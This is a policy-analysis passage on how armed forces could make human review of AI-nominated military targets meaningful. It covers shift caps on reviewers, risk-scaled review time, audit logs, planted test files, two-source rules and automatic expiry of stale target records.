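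In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. They argued that having a person in the loop cannot prevent the lethal results of faster targeting and may amount to "rubber-stamping". They also asked states to disclose how they use AI in combat, and technology companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for targeting.

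As evidence, the statement cited nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the American strikes on Iran. CENTCOM counted 1,200 after two days and about 2,000 after four. The error doesn't affect the argument about rubber-stamping, but that argument omits the drawbacks of a halt. A halt would stop the software that nominates targets, along with any software that flags old intelligence or finds a clinic on a public map. A force without either kind of software could still bomb from an outdated list, as NATO did in Belgrade.

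### Giving reviewers enough time

Neither the law nor the proposed bills specify the conditions for a good review, so armed forces would have to set them. Giving reviewers new evidence would probably prevent more wrong strikes than giving them extra minutes with the same file, but they need a minimum amount of time to use that evidence.

The simplest way to protect reviewers' time is to cap how many nominations one person may handle in a shift, so that a growing queue doesn't gradually shorten every review. Suppose twenty reviewers each work eight hours a day with a cap of 30. They can handle 600 targets a day, with an average of 16 minutes for each. If the software nominates 1,000, the force must add 14 reviewers, let 400 targets wait or drop some of them.

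No armed force is known to have adopted such a cap, but American medical laboratories have one. In the 1980s, overworked technicians missed signs of cervical cancer in smear tests. Federal rules under a 1988 law now limit a technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technicians pass as negative.

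With a cap on approvals, a force would have to approve fewer targets or add staff, and a commander would need the power to lift the cap when troops were under attack. Recording who lifted it, why and for how long would keep the exception from becoming routine. A cap also can't ensure that officers spend the available time reviewing targets. An officer could approve 30 targets in ten minutes and spend the rest of the shift on other work.

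A force could also scale review time to the number of civilians at risk. The invented example below uses 250 hours of work for 1,000 targets, an average of 15 minutes each.

| Surroundings | Targets | Minutes for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Edge of a town | 300 | 20 | 100 |
| Dense neighbourhood | 100 | 60 | 100 |

This directs effort to the cases where a mistake would kill the most people, but allows more mistakes about targets in open country. Armed forces already assign authority in a similar way, sending strikes with higher estimates of civilian deaths to more senior officers. American doctrine also reserves vetting by the intelligence agencies for riskier targets. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in Gaza the effort depended instead on the target's rank, so a junior militant's home got the shortest check even when it was full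 of relatives.

The weakness is that someone has to estimate the danger before the review begins. If that estimate comes from the target file, a school listed as part of a naval base gets the least scrutiny. The force would need to base the estimate on separate data, such as population maps or recent phone activity.

### Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

Software can log when a reviewer opened a target file, which images they viewed and whether they refused the target. These logs can help people outside the room detect rubber-stamping, as similar records did when they revealed 1.2-second reviews at the health insurer Cigna. Logging adds little labour. The main difficulties are storage, secrecy and likely resistance from commanders who don't want investigators to read the logs.

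The Senate's NDAA text would preserve the data and logic behind target selection, and a separate bill by Mark Kelly would preserve records of targeting decisions. Just Security notes that the proposals give little guidance on what information a force must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. Review times and refusals would be easy to add to these records. But they would be poor performance goals, because reviewers could meet them without reviewing carefully, for example by leaving a file open for ten minutes or refusing valid targets at random to reach a 5 per cent quota.

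Mixing files with known mistakes into reviewers' normal work directly measures the share of mistakes they catch. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. The inserted images also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners notice them.

In a cell that reviews 1,000 targets a day, 20 planted files would make up 2 per cent of the work and, at 15 minutes each, take five hours of staff time. If reviewers caught 160 of the 200 files planted over ten days, the catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. Commanders could then raise the number of targets reviewed each day and see whether the catch rate fell.

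The force could use fictitious sites or run the test in an exercise so that a planted file does not cause a real strike. No force has published how often reviewers catch planted files in such a test. Congress may eventually need those figures, because Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for some autonomous weapons only if their error rate did not exceed that of human operators doing similar work. Applying that standard would require measuring the operators' error rate too.

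### Bringing in new evidence

To catch an error that isn't visible in the file, a reviewer needs a source that doesn't share it. A force could require two independent sources before approving a target, such as a recent image and an intercepted conversation. Suppose each source wrongly identifies 5 per cent of civilian buildings as military. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify about 25 of every 10,000 civilian buildings. If the second source copies the first source's answer half the time, both will misidentify about 263.

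The rule therefore works only if staff know where each piece of information came from. A new report based on the old database entry would add no evidence. Finding an independent second source might take fifteen minutes, or much longer if a drone has to fly to the site. If a launcher is about to move, a commander might reasonably accept one strong source, such as live video.

The Israeli military reportedly had a similar rule for Lavender's predictions and relaxed it at the start of the war in Gaza. If officers can relax the rule whenever the number of targets rises, it gives the least protection when they are busiest. Software could enforce the rule by holding each target until someone attaches the second source or a named commander signs an exception.

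Automatic expiry would keep outdated records off strike lists. Every entry in the target database would carry the date when someone last checked it against new evidence, and the software would exclude the entry once that check was too old. A 180-day limit would have blocked the Minab target, which was based on seven-year-old images, until someone checked it again.

The workload depends mostly on the time limit. Checking 5,000 targets for fifteen minutes each takes 1,250 hours. With a limit of 180 days, that is about seven hours a day, or one analyst's shift. A limit of 30 days would require almost 42 hours of analyst time a day and far more satellite images. The force could set a short limit for targets near homes and a long one for isolated bunkers.

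The Pentagon already puts an expiry date on its own policies. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is valid only for a limited period. After Minab, CENTCOM tightened its rules for updating planned targets, but the public accounts don't mention an automatic block. At the start of a war, a commander with 400 expired targets would be under strong pressure to renew them all at once. To prevent that, the software could reject a renewal unless the analyst attached an image newer than the last check and recorded what it showed.
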